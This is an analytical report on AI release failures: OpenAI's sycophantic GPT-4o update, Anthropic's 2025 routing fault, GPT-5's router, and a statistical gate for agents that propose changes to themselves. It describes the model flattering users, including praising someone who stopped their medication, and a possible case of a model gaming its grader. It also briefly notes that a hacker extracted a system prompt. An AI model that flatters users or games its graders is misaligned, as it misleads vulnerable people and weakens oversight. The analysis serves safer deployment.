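Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how OpenAI then selected a version, based on interviews they and their New York Times colleagues held with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had created many versions of the model with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI kept the few with the best intelligence and safety scores and tested those on users. Staff came to call the winning version HH.

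### How the changes could combine to cause the fault

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A simplified example shows how this could happen even if each change looked harmless.

Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are

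candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w.

The candid reply scores higher as long as w is below one third. Suppose three changes each move 0.12 of the weight from the primary signal to approval. One change gives w = 0.12 and two give 0.24, so the candid reply still scores higher. All three give 0.36, and training starts to favour flattery. Testing each change alone, or even every pair, would not have revealed the problem.

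We don't know how much each change contributed to the model's sycophancy, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and its postmortem gives no results from retraining the model without each change. The company has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt, including an instruction to match the user's "vibe". That instruction may also have contributed, but the postmortem does not mention it.

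Another company's experience shows why thumbs-up ratings make a poor training target. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chat models in production, users often left the model's clarifying questions unrated and rated the final answer instead, so the ratings favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common. When the developers compared model versions, predicted thumbs-up ratings still agreed closely with their main preference model. They concluded that they could use the predictions to help rank responses, but should not train the model directly to maximize them.

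### What each check found

OpenAI put the combined model through several kinds of review before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions such as suicide and health | HH was among the top scorers on intelligence and safety |
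| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage | Favourable |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Excessive agreement with the user | None in the deployment process |

This evidence covered many kinds of task, but none of the scored tests measured how far the model tailored its answers to what the user wanted to hear. They would not have detected a model that solved every maths problem but also praised a dangerous decision.

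OpenAI could have avoided this gap, since its own Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note, Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief, which excludes mistakes the model would make anyway. Developers could test for this offline by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken view included, and counting how often the model changes its answer to agree. The test would not cover everything that went wrong in April. OpenAI also found that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and detecting those faults requires someone to judge whole conversations.

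A sycophancy test might not have been enough either, because OpenAI used its existing evaluations for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block launches.

### Why the live test favoured the fault

The A/B test measured approval partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also helped train the model, so it was not an independent check. According to four employees who spoke to the New York Times, users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Either a better model or a more flattering one could produce that result.

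Later research supports the second possibility. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study of 11 AI models, published in *Science* in March 2026. The models sided with people in personal dilemmas 49% more often than other humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they themselves were right.

OpenAI could have learned more by scoring a small random sample of responses from both versions for sycophancy than by running a larger A/B test, which would only have measured the same preference more precisely. If the share of sycophantic responses had doubled from 4% to 8%, about 550 responses from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Even a tiny A/B test on ChatGPT produces that many responses.

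### The expert testers' objection

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told them the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became a formal objection. How clearly testers identify a problem matters because a team can write a test for a named fault more quickly than for a report that the model seems "slightly off".

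OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, but later said that launching it was the wrong decision. The developer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting favourable metrics over its testers (Willison, 2025).

Experts should not win every such dispute, because a veto based on feel alone could block a useful change, such as a new tone that users have good reason to prefer. The decision should depend on whether the favourable metric is relevant to the objection. Here the testers worried that the model was trying too hard to please, so evidence that it had pleased people could not resolve their concern.

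It could even strengthen the objection. Suppose the testers' unease puts the probability of a sycophancy problem at 30%. A sycophantic model has a 90% chance of winning the A/B test, and a sound one has a 60% chance. After a win, the probability of a problem is

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 39%.

The favourable result should therefore have made the team slightly more worried. It would have done better to delay the launch for a few days and test the specific concern, for example by writing prompts in which users propose bad plans and asking people to judge the replies without knowing which version produced them.

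### Rollout and rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | It completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | It monitored early use while users complained publicly |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | It changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | It began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
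| Late on Tuesday 29 April | All users had an earlier version |

The prompt change was quick but could have only a limited effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's outputs less than further training does. The full rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it switched models.

The rollback did not fully remove the fault, because it restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

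If the A/B test compared HH with GG, the incumbent at the time, it could have shown only how much worse HH was than a version that already had the problem. A team that compares each candidate only with its predecessor can accept a series of small declines that add up to a large one. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version as well would reveal the cumulative decline.

### What a slower rollout would have caught

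OpenAI rolled the update out to all users in about a day, and everyone had it for roughly four days. Giving it to 5% of users for two weeks would have been equivalent to giving it to everyone for 0.7 days, or about one sixth of the actual exposure.

A longer canary using the same metrics would not have caught the fault. Thumbs ratings, preferences and daily return rates all favoured HH, so more data would only have strengthened the case for release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, concedes that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But measuring retention for longer wouldn't solve this alone, because people may keep returning to a chatbot that harms them.

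Complaints might have revealed the problem during a canary. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a 5% canary would still have reached 25 million people, enough for many embarrassing screenshots to appear. However, the smaller A/B test had not stopped the launch, and users in an unannounced canary would not know that they had a new version. Their complaints would also be mixed with complaints about the old version, so OpenAI would have had to compare complaint rates between the two groups and read what people wrote.

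The evidence therefore justified keeping the update in a small test while the team measured sycophancy. If the update had proved too sycophantic, OpenAI could have withdrawn it before most people saw it.

### OpenAI's remedies and later results

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality, even when A/B results look good and the evidence against the model is qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, give expert testing more weight, improve its offline and live tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

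Another proposal was an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users would try some updates before launch and give feedback. In written comments, users can explain that a model is flattering them, which they cannot do with a thumbs-up. But volunteers who enjoy testing chatbots may be quick to spot flattery, while someone in a mental health crisis may neither volunteer nor recognize the problem. An alpha phase would therefore complement the sycophancy evaluations but could not replace them.

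OpenAI used some of these remedies for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On an offline evaluation where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, a measurement it lacked in April. The proportion of sycophantic responses was 69% lower than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paid users. If similar graders produced both the training reward and these results, the model may have learned to satisfy the grader, so outside evidence is valuable. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites two independent studies, one of GPT-5.2 and one of GPT-5.6 Sol, that also found safer behaviour around delusions or dependence.

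When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, user backlash led it to restore access for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. After people complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer and reported that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, in an announcement quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*.

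Reducing flattery can also make a model worse in other ways. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its length-adjusted score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. On MentalHealthBench it fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97, and if the old one had a similar error, chance would seldom produce a drop that large.

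OpenAI published these losses, as it had promised to do with known limitations. But Infobae reports that the AI news site Mixed criticized the release note for including no comparative results on flattery. Without those results, readers cannot judge whether the improvement was worth the extra errors.

### The case that the process worked

OpenAI argues that evaluations will never catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. On this view, the release process worked in April. The company responded to complaints over a single weekend, softening the behaviour with a new prompt, and restored an earlier model by Tuesday. Waiting for tests that cover every flaw in a chatbot's personality would also delay improvements that people want.

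OpenAI rolled the update back quickly, but a rollback cannot change what someone did on the model's advice. Stewart, Linford and Ronald (2025), in *OpenAI pulls ‘annoying’ and ‘sycophantic’ ChatGPT version*, describe a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped their medication and received the reply "I am so proud of you." *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts Bloomberg's finding that the model would write affirmations celebrating hunger for a user pretending to have an eating disorder. These two examples, a screenshot and a staged test, cannot show how common such replies were or whether anyone acted on them, but they do show that the possible harm went well beyond annoyance.

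Even rare harm matters when so many people are exposed. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same share of April's 500 million weekly users would be 350,000 people, a rough estimate of how many vulnerable people a full release could reach, not of how many the update harmed. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it had no ready way to find those people and offer help as a compensating action.

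The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalizations and three deaths. The reporting covers several months and more than one version of the model, so those cases cannot be attributed to the April update.

The speed of the response also depended on how obvious the fault was. María Victoria Carro, an AI researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN that sycophancy reduces trust when it is too obvious. HH praised people so lavishly that they mocked it in public. GG was less extreme, and it became ChatGPT's default model again after the rollback.

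## A routing fault that grew: Claude in August and September 2025

In August 2025, some users of Claude Sonnet 4 got worse answers because their requests went to the wrong servers. Unlike OpenAI's April update, this fault did not come from a change to the model. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in its worst hour. Anthropic does not say whether a person or an AI system wrote the routing changes.

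### What a request router does

A large AI service runs many copies of the same model. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware (Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs) and sells access through its own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Servers that share a configuration form a pool. For each request, a router picks a suitable pool and then a server with spare capacity. Load balancing means spreading requests so that no server becomes overloaded.

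In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Shorter requests were supposed to go to other servers.

Many routers are also "sticky", meaning they tend to send a follow-up message to the server that handled the previous one. OpenAI's documentation gives the reason for its own service, where a conversation's prompt cache sits on an individual machine and a later request can reuse it only by reaching that machine. In tests on coding sessions, *Compositional Performance Modeling of LLM Inference Clusters with Hierarchical KV Caching* (2026) found that keeping each session on one server cut the input that needed fresh processing by 46% to 48% but hardly changed total response times.

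Moving a cached conversation between servers is possible but slow. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cached conversation of 100,000 tokens with MiniMax-M2.5 takes up about 27 GB, which needs 2.7 seconds to cross a fast network link. On the platform studied in that paper, the router kept each user mostly on one server in quiet periods but spread their requests over many servers in busy ones. Anthropic has not published how strongly its own routing favours the server that handled a user's previous request.

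### How the fault grew

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | About 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests began going to the long-context servers |
| 25 and 26 August | New deployments introduced two unrelated faults |
| 29 August | A routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to the long-context servers |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers |
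| 4 September | Anthropic deployed a fix to the routing logic |
| By 16 September | The fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI |
| By 18 September | The fix had reached Bedrock |

Anthropic does not explain in the postmortem why short requests got worse answers on the long-context servers, or how the load-balancing change sent more of them there. A simple mechanism could explain the increase. For example, a faulty rule might let the router treat the long-context pool as suitable for short requests, and the load balancer might give that pool 0.8% of them. If an engineer then raised the pool's share to 16% to use its spare capacity, the load balancer would work as intended and 20 times as many short requests would be misrouted.

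The misrouting rate varied greatly between platforms. On Bedrock it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, or four in a million. A company using Claude through Vertex AI could therefore have tested it thoroughly during the worst hour and found nothing wrong.

### A small share of requests, a large share of users

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the incident had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This figure is compatible with a misrouting rate of 0.8%, because each person sends many requests. If every request has the same probability p of going to the wrong server, independently of the others, the probability that a user with n requests has at least one misrouted is

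1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.008, the chance of at least one misrouted request reaches 30% at about 45 requests. One programming task can easily produce that many, because Claude Code sends a new request each time a tool returns a result. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, two requests give a 29% chance.

For someone who used Claude Code throughout August, the formula gives a probability much higher than 30%. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a user with 1,000 requests would be almost certain to have at least one misrouted. Some users made only a few requests or used other models, which would lower the overall figure. Sticky routing would also lower it, because requests are then not independent. After one request goes to the wrong server, the chance that the next one does too may be close to 100% instead of 0.8%.

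Suppose each user makes 200 requests, in eight sessions of 25, and the average misrouting rate is 0.8%. The table compares a router that assigns each request separately with one that assigns each session once and never moves it.

| | Separate assignment | Fully sticky sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average misrouted requests per user | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Users with at least one misrouted request | 80% | 6% |
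| Misrouted requests per affected user | 2 | 26 |

In the sticky case, the formula still works if n is the number of sessions, since each user has only eight independent chances of a bad assignment. Anthropic says follow-ups were "likely" to return to the same wrong server, so the true values are between the two columns.

With sticky routing, the fault therefore affects fewer people but harms each of them more. A programmer can work around two poor replies in 200. After a whole session of poor replies, with each edit building on the last, the programmer may reasonably conclude that the model has become worse, while a colleague with the same subscription notices nothing.

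The 30% figure measures only how many people the fault affected. It counts someone who got one bad reply the same as someone who got bad replies all afternoon, and Anthropic has not published how many users had long runs of misrouted requests. The company's first detailed notice, *Model output quality* (2025), mentioned only a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. This was accurate for most of August, but it gave customers little idea of how many people were affected. The notice, dated 9 September, also called the problem resolved, although the fix did not reach every platform until the following week.

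### Why diagnosis took so long

The two other faults produced similar complaints at almost the same time. A misconfiguration introduced to the TPU servers on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The other fault was in a compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. It sometimes excluded the most probable next word from the model's choices, and its appearance depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it only in Haiku 3.5 but suspected it also affected other models.

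On 30 August, any of the three faults could have caused a Sonnet 4 user's bad answer. The Opus fault also offered a ready explanation. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice in which Anthropic blames a software rollout for 56.5 hours of poor answers and says it has reversed the rollout for Opus 4.1. Anyone who took later complaints for lingering effects of that problem would have missed the routing fault, which was growing at the time. As with Claude Code in 2026, several faults with different dates looked like one vague decline.

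Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not connect the two at first because the change seemed ordinary. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports speculation that Anthropic was throttling the service or had quietly swapped models. Anthropic replied that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its account is consistent with what users saw, since the load-balancing change had lowered quality by accident.

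Ordinary monitoring was unlikely to catch the fault. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of faults in AI services, calls a failure "silent" if the server reports success and passes every health check but gives a bad answer. A bad answer to a short request misrouted to a long-context server fits this description.

Anthropic's quality evaluations should have filled the gap, but they did not show the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was because the evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer can still be right.

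Dilution probably made the fault harder to detect. Suppose Sonnet 4 solves 80% of test tasks on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of tasks are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points, which no practical test would detect. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 3.2 points, which could still easily be chance, because the difference between two runs of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the evaluation connects directly to a correctly configured server, the fault does not lower the score at all.

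Privacy rules slowed the search for examples. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not freely collect and compare the bad sessions from late August. They depended on reports sent through the thumbs-down button or the `/bug` command, and many users who got one odd reply would not bother to report it.

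This fault can be found without reading any conversations, using only the length of each request and the pool that served it, so looser privacy rules were not the only possible remedy. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a service with a million requests a day would log 8,000 short requests on long-context servers each day. A simple count would reveal the problem if someone had already written down that the number should be zero. Anthropic does not say whether it kept such a count.

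### Testing the route that users take

Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and spot checks before a release and then deployed to small canary groups. After the incident, it promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. An hourly test that goes through the same router as customers' requests might detect a fault that a load-balancing change introduces three weeks after release, too late for a pre-release test to detect.

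It still needs enough misrouted requests. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, only about one question in an hourly set of 100 would go to the wrong pool. Testing each pool separately is much more efficient. With the success rates assumed above, running 100 short tasks on each pool would reveal the 20-point gap about nine times out of ten, even if the faulty pool served almost no one.

Customers cannot choose the pool, so they have to detect changes from outside. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use prompts for which two different words are almost equally likely to begin the answer. A tiny change in the model shifts those odds, so repeating such a prompt and counting the answers is a cheap and sensitive test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used an earlier method, which tracks the probabilities that some services report for each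 word. It checked 189 endpoints hourly for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none confirmed by the providers.

These methods work best when a change affects every request. Suppose the right servers return each of two words half the time and the wrong servers always return the same one. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise that word's share from 50% to 50.4%, and a customer would need roughly 245,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it to detect the difference reliably. Misrouting 16% would raise the share to 58%, and about 600 answers from each period would be enough.

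The routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests during the weeks when nobody noticed it, and reached its peak of 16% only four days before the first fix. Chauvin and colleagues cite the Claude incident as one that went unnoticed for weeks despite that peak, but a fault affecting 0.8% of requests is much harder to detect than one affecting 16%.

Software engineers have also asked for more conventional tests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, who criticized the apparent absence of unit tests and Anthropic's plan to rely more on evaluations. He was writing about the compiler fault, but his point applies at least as well to routing, because a test can determine whether a short request reached the right pool without judging the quality of the answer, which may be a matter of degree.

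### GPT-5's automatic router

OpenAI had a different routing failure in the same month. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models with a router that chose between quick answers and slower reasoning. On 8 August 2025, the day after the launch, Sam Altman wrote that this "autoswitcher" had been out of service for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) explains that some queries had not reached the reasoning model. Benchmark scores for the reasoning model could not have revealed this failure, because they apply only when the router selects that model.

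Altman did not say how many requests were affected, and the router was only one cause of disappointment. Axios notes that the quick model was a smaller advance than the reasoning model, and many people missed GPT-4o. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, adds that many users thought GPT-5 was a single model, so they took a poor answer as typical of it. OpenAI promised to show more clearly which model was answering.

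OpenAI also adjusted the rule that decided when to use reasoning, so that users would get "the right model more often". The rule could evidently be improved even when the router was running. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan.

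Choosing the right model for each question remains difficult. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions. None beat a router that chose at random between two well-selected models at the same average cost, and one scored 10.5 points lower. The researchers work for an AI company, Fastino Labs, but their own router did not beat random choice either. The comparison covers single questions, not long conversations. Still, it suggests that any new routing rule, whether written by a person or an AI, should at least outperform a random split that costs the same.

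### When a routing change alters exposure

The router controls what share of requests reaches each version or pool, so changing it can increase the exposure of something that nobody is releasing. From 5 to 29 August, the long-context servers accidentally received short requests at about the rate of a small canary, but there was no control group and no decision at the end. The load-balancing change then increased that rate up to twentyfold.

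Engineers who judged the load-balancing change by its purpose would have checked waiting times and idle capacity, and both might have improved. An AI system tuning routing rules for the same goals could make the same mistake faster. If the long-context servers were idle and its score did not include answer quality, sending them more requests would improve the score.

A request router can use the same safeguard as Google's scheduler, which excludes unsuitable machines before AlphaEvolve's rule scores the rest. People would control the list of eligible pools, and the automated rule would choose only among those. But Anthropic's fault was in how requests were matched to pools, so the safeguard depends on that list being correct. Before a load-balancing change gives any pool a much larger share of requests, engineers should test that pool with the kinds of request it will receive.

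## Choosing the stage from the evidence

After testing a candidate, a team still has to decide how many requests to send it next and which permissions to grant it. Lonkar proposes a rule for this called Evidence-Governed Evolution (EGE), for agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memory, tools or routing. Lonkar has tried it only in a simulation, but it quantifies how much evidence a cautious team would need.

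### What a candidate has to pass

EGE works in this order:

1. Freeze the candidate. Any later edit makes it a new candidate, which has to start again.
2. Run it on fresh cases that played no part in writing or choosing it.
3. Require a meaningful gain over the incumbent on at least one goal, with the minimum gain fixed beforehand.
4. Test every protected capability, meaning something the system already does well and that a change must not worsen by more than a stated margin. This takes a non-inferiority test, a statistical test that the candidate is not worse than a reference by more than that margin.
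5. Apply fixed permission checks, such as which tools the candidate may call and which data it may read. A high score cannot make up for failing one.
6. Run a canary with preset limits on traffic, tools and time, and a preset rule for stopping.

The reference for protected capabilities is a fixed older version, not the incumbent. If each change may lower accuracy by up to 2 points, ten changes that each pass against their predecessor could lower it by 20 points in total, but only by 2 if each is tested against a fixed version. A team will eventually want a newer reference, and EGE then requires a separate test of the new reference against the old one. These tolerances add up, so after three replacements that may each lose 1 point, a candidate allowed to score 2 points below the current reference could be 5 points below the original.

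A candidate that does not pass may still be good. If its test results are too uncertain to tell, Lonkar calls the outcome inconclusive and keeps the incumbent. The team may collect more cases only if it planned to beforehand, because testing until a candidate passes would invalidate the error control.

### The lower bound

All scores run from 0 to 1. On n fresh "audit" cases, the everyday grader scores the candidate and its comparator, and d̄ is the average difference between them. On m separate "calibration" cases, a trusted procedure, such as a panel of human judges, scores both versions as well. The average amount by which the everyday grader overstates the difference is w̄. The lower bound on the true difference is

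L = d̄ − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w̄ − √(8 ln(1/c) / m).

The two square roots allow for chance in the two samples, and e and c are the error probabilities the team accepts for each. The candidate passes on the goal if L is at least the minimum gain, and on a protected capability if L is no lower than minus the margin.

An agent that proposes changes indefinitely would eventually get a bad one through any test with a constant error rate. EGE therefore gives each new candidate a smaller share of a total error budget α:

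e = c = 3α / (π² j² R),

where R is the number of tests per candidate and j counts every candidate so far, including rejected ones. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these shares never add up to more than α. With α at 5%, the chance that the statistical tests ever accept a candidate that misses one of its requirements is at most 5%, however many the agent proposes. The count must never restart, or an agent could keep trying at the easier early thresholds.

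The guarantee holds only if the cases are independent and resemble real use. It also applies only to the average score, which can hide rare disasters. A candidate that wipes a database once in 10,000 tasks loses only 0.0001 from its average score. Lonkar recommends a separate hard limit for such events.

### How many cases the bound requires

The sample sizes depend on the gap g, the amount by which the candidate's true performance exceeds the threshold. To make a pass very likely, it is enough to have

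n ≥ 8 ln(1/e) / (λ²g²) and m ≥ 32 ln(1/c) / ((1 − λ)²g²),

where λ is the share of the gap that the team reserves for uncertainty in the audit sample. With a 5% error budget, two tests, a gap of 0.2 and an even split (λ = 0.5), the requirements per metric are:

| Candidate | Audit cases | Calibration cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 3,904 | 15,616 |
| Tenth | 7,588 | 30,352 |

A gap of 0.2 is large compared with the gain of about 0.058 that Alibaba's sports prompt made on this scale. If the team had required a gain of at least 0.02, the gap would have been 0.038, and the first candidate would have needed about 109,000 audit cases and 435,000 calibration cases. Few teams could collect that many cases for one prompt edit.

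The calibration requirement also undermines the case for using the everyday grader at all. If the team scored every case with the trusted procedure instead, the same formula for a gap of 0.2 would require only 976 cases rather than 15,616. The correction needs so many cases because it allows for the two graders disagreeing completely on any question. If they usually agree, a bound based on how much their scores actually vary could require far fewer cases. Lonkar mentions such bounds but does not work one out for EGE.

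A smaller team can follow EGE's steps in the same order without this bound. Freezing the candidate and fixing the margins in advance takes almost no effort, and a few hundred fresh cases, carefully scored by people, will still reveal large losses.

### What the simulation found

Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns for each combination of grader bias and sample size, with ten candidates per campaign. Each candidate had an equal chance of being beneficial, with a true gain of 0.25, or harmful, with a true loss of 0.10. The minimum gain was 0.05.

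When the grader overstated gains by 0.25, the uncorrected gate accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns, while the corrected gate accepted none. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidates by chance, so the uncorrected gate probably accepted a harmful candidate in every campaign that had one. But this difference depends on the numbers chosen. With a bias of 0.10, harmful candidates appeared to gain nothing, which was below the minimum, so the uncorrected gate also rejected them all.

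The correction works only if the calibration cases resemble the audit cases. In another test, the grader's bias was 0.25 on the audit cases but 0.05 on the calibration cases. The corrected gate accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns, even with samples of 100,000 cases. A team could make this mistake by calibrating its grader on short conversations and then using it on long ones.

With 5,000 cases in each sample, the corrected gate accepted 52.6% of beneficial candidates when the grader had no bias, 76.2% at a bias of 0.10 and 65.7% at 0.25. These figures should be almost equal because the correction subtracts the bias, and a calculation from the stated design gives about 68% for each. With roughly 15,000 beneficial candidates per condition, chance should change each figure by less than a percentage point. Lonkar does not explain the differences, and the simulation's code may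 not match its description. At 20,000 cases the gate accepted every beneficial candidate, so the discrepancy affects estimates of how often a small audit would reject good changes.

### From evidence to stage

EGE permits a candidate to enter a canary but does not set the canary's size. Lonkar suggests sorting changes into risk tiers, from wording changes to new access to money or sensitive data, and using the tier to set the canary's limits and determine who must approve it. The team should choose the tier before seeing any results, so that nobody lowers the tier because the scores look good.

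The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a similar approach for medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed grid that classifies devices by how far they act on their own and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Evidence of performance could range from tests on past patient data, through shadow deployment, to a prospective study.

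The table below applies the same reasoning to AI-generated changes. Its pairings are judgements based on the cases, and no experiment has tested them.

| Evidence so far | Claim it supports | Widest stage if errors are minor and reversible | Widest stage if errors are severe or permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score on cases that guided the search | The candidate runs and may be better | Shadow run | Sandbox |
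| Gain on fresh cases, protected capabilities within their margins, code and permissions reviewed | It is better offline on cases like those | Small canary | Shadow run |
| The above, plus a shadow run with acceptable answers, speed and cost | It can handle the current mix of requests | Larger canary | Canary in which a person approves each action |
| Canary that beats a concurrent control and does no worse on separate measures of harm | It is better for similar users, at that load, over that period | Full deployment in steps, with soak periods | Limited production |
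| Months of limited production, including long sessions and busy periods | It is reliable within the boundary | Full deployment | Full deployment with the same tasks and permissions |

The evidence for Alibaba's sports prompt was a gain on held-out questions and an audit of its wording. A wrong answer about a basketball player is easy to correct, so a small canary would be reasonable once the team had checked the protected capabilities. The same evidence for an agent that issues refunds would justify only a shadow run, because the company may not be able to recover a mistaken refund.

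Evidence about a candidate change is rarely equally good for every condition of use. The stage should depend on the weakest evidence relevant to the possible harm. For example, Anthropic's caching change for Claude Code applied only to sessions that resumed after a long break, and few tests included such sessions. The change should therefore have been in a canary, however well it had performed under other conditions.

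OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why the canary row requires separate measures of harm. The update did better in its A/B test on thumbs-up ratings and return visits, but flattery could raise both. It should have stayed in a small test until OpenAI had measured sycophancy directly.

### Widening the exposure step by step

Suppose a candidate has handled 300 requests without failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is likely to be below about 3/300, or 1%. If the team can tolerate five expected failures in the next step, it can allow 5 / 0.01 = 500 requests. If those also succeed, the candidate has handled 800 requests without failure, the bound falls to 3/800 = 0.375%, and the next step can include 5 / 0.00375, or about 1,333 requests.

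This release schedule illustrates the reasoning and has not been tested. It is valid only for requests like those already tested, and it does not correct for checking the results repeatedly. Dividing a 5% error budget across successive checks, as EGE does across candidates, would reduce the first two steps to about 430 and 750 requests.

A step can also produce more failures than the expected five. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, a step of 500 requests would produce more than five about 38% of the time. The team therefore still needs a rule for stopping partway through a step.

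A single failure among the 500 requests would not have to end the release. The bound after 800 runs would then be about 0.59%, which would allow a next step of about 840 requests. The team should first find out what went wrong, because the calculation counts a minor formatting error and a leaked address the same way.

The tolerance accounts for the severity of a failure. A team might accept five wrong sports answers but only 0.1 expected deletions of a customer's record. After the same 300 clean runs, the deletion tolerance would allow just 10 requests, and each later step would be only about 3% larger than the last. Justifying permission to delete records this way would be very slow, so it makes more sense to require a person's approval or block deletion altogether.

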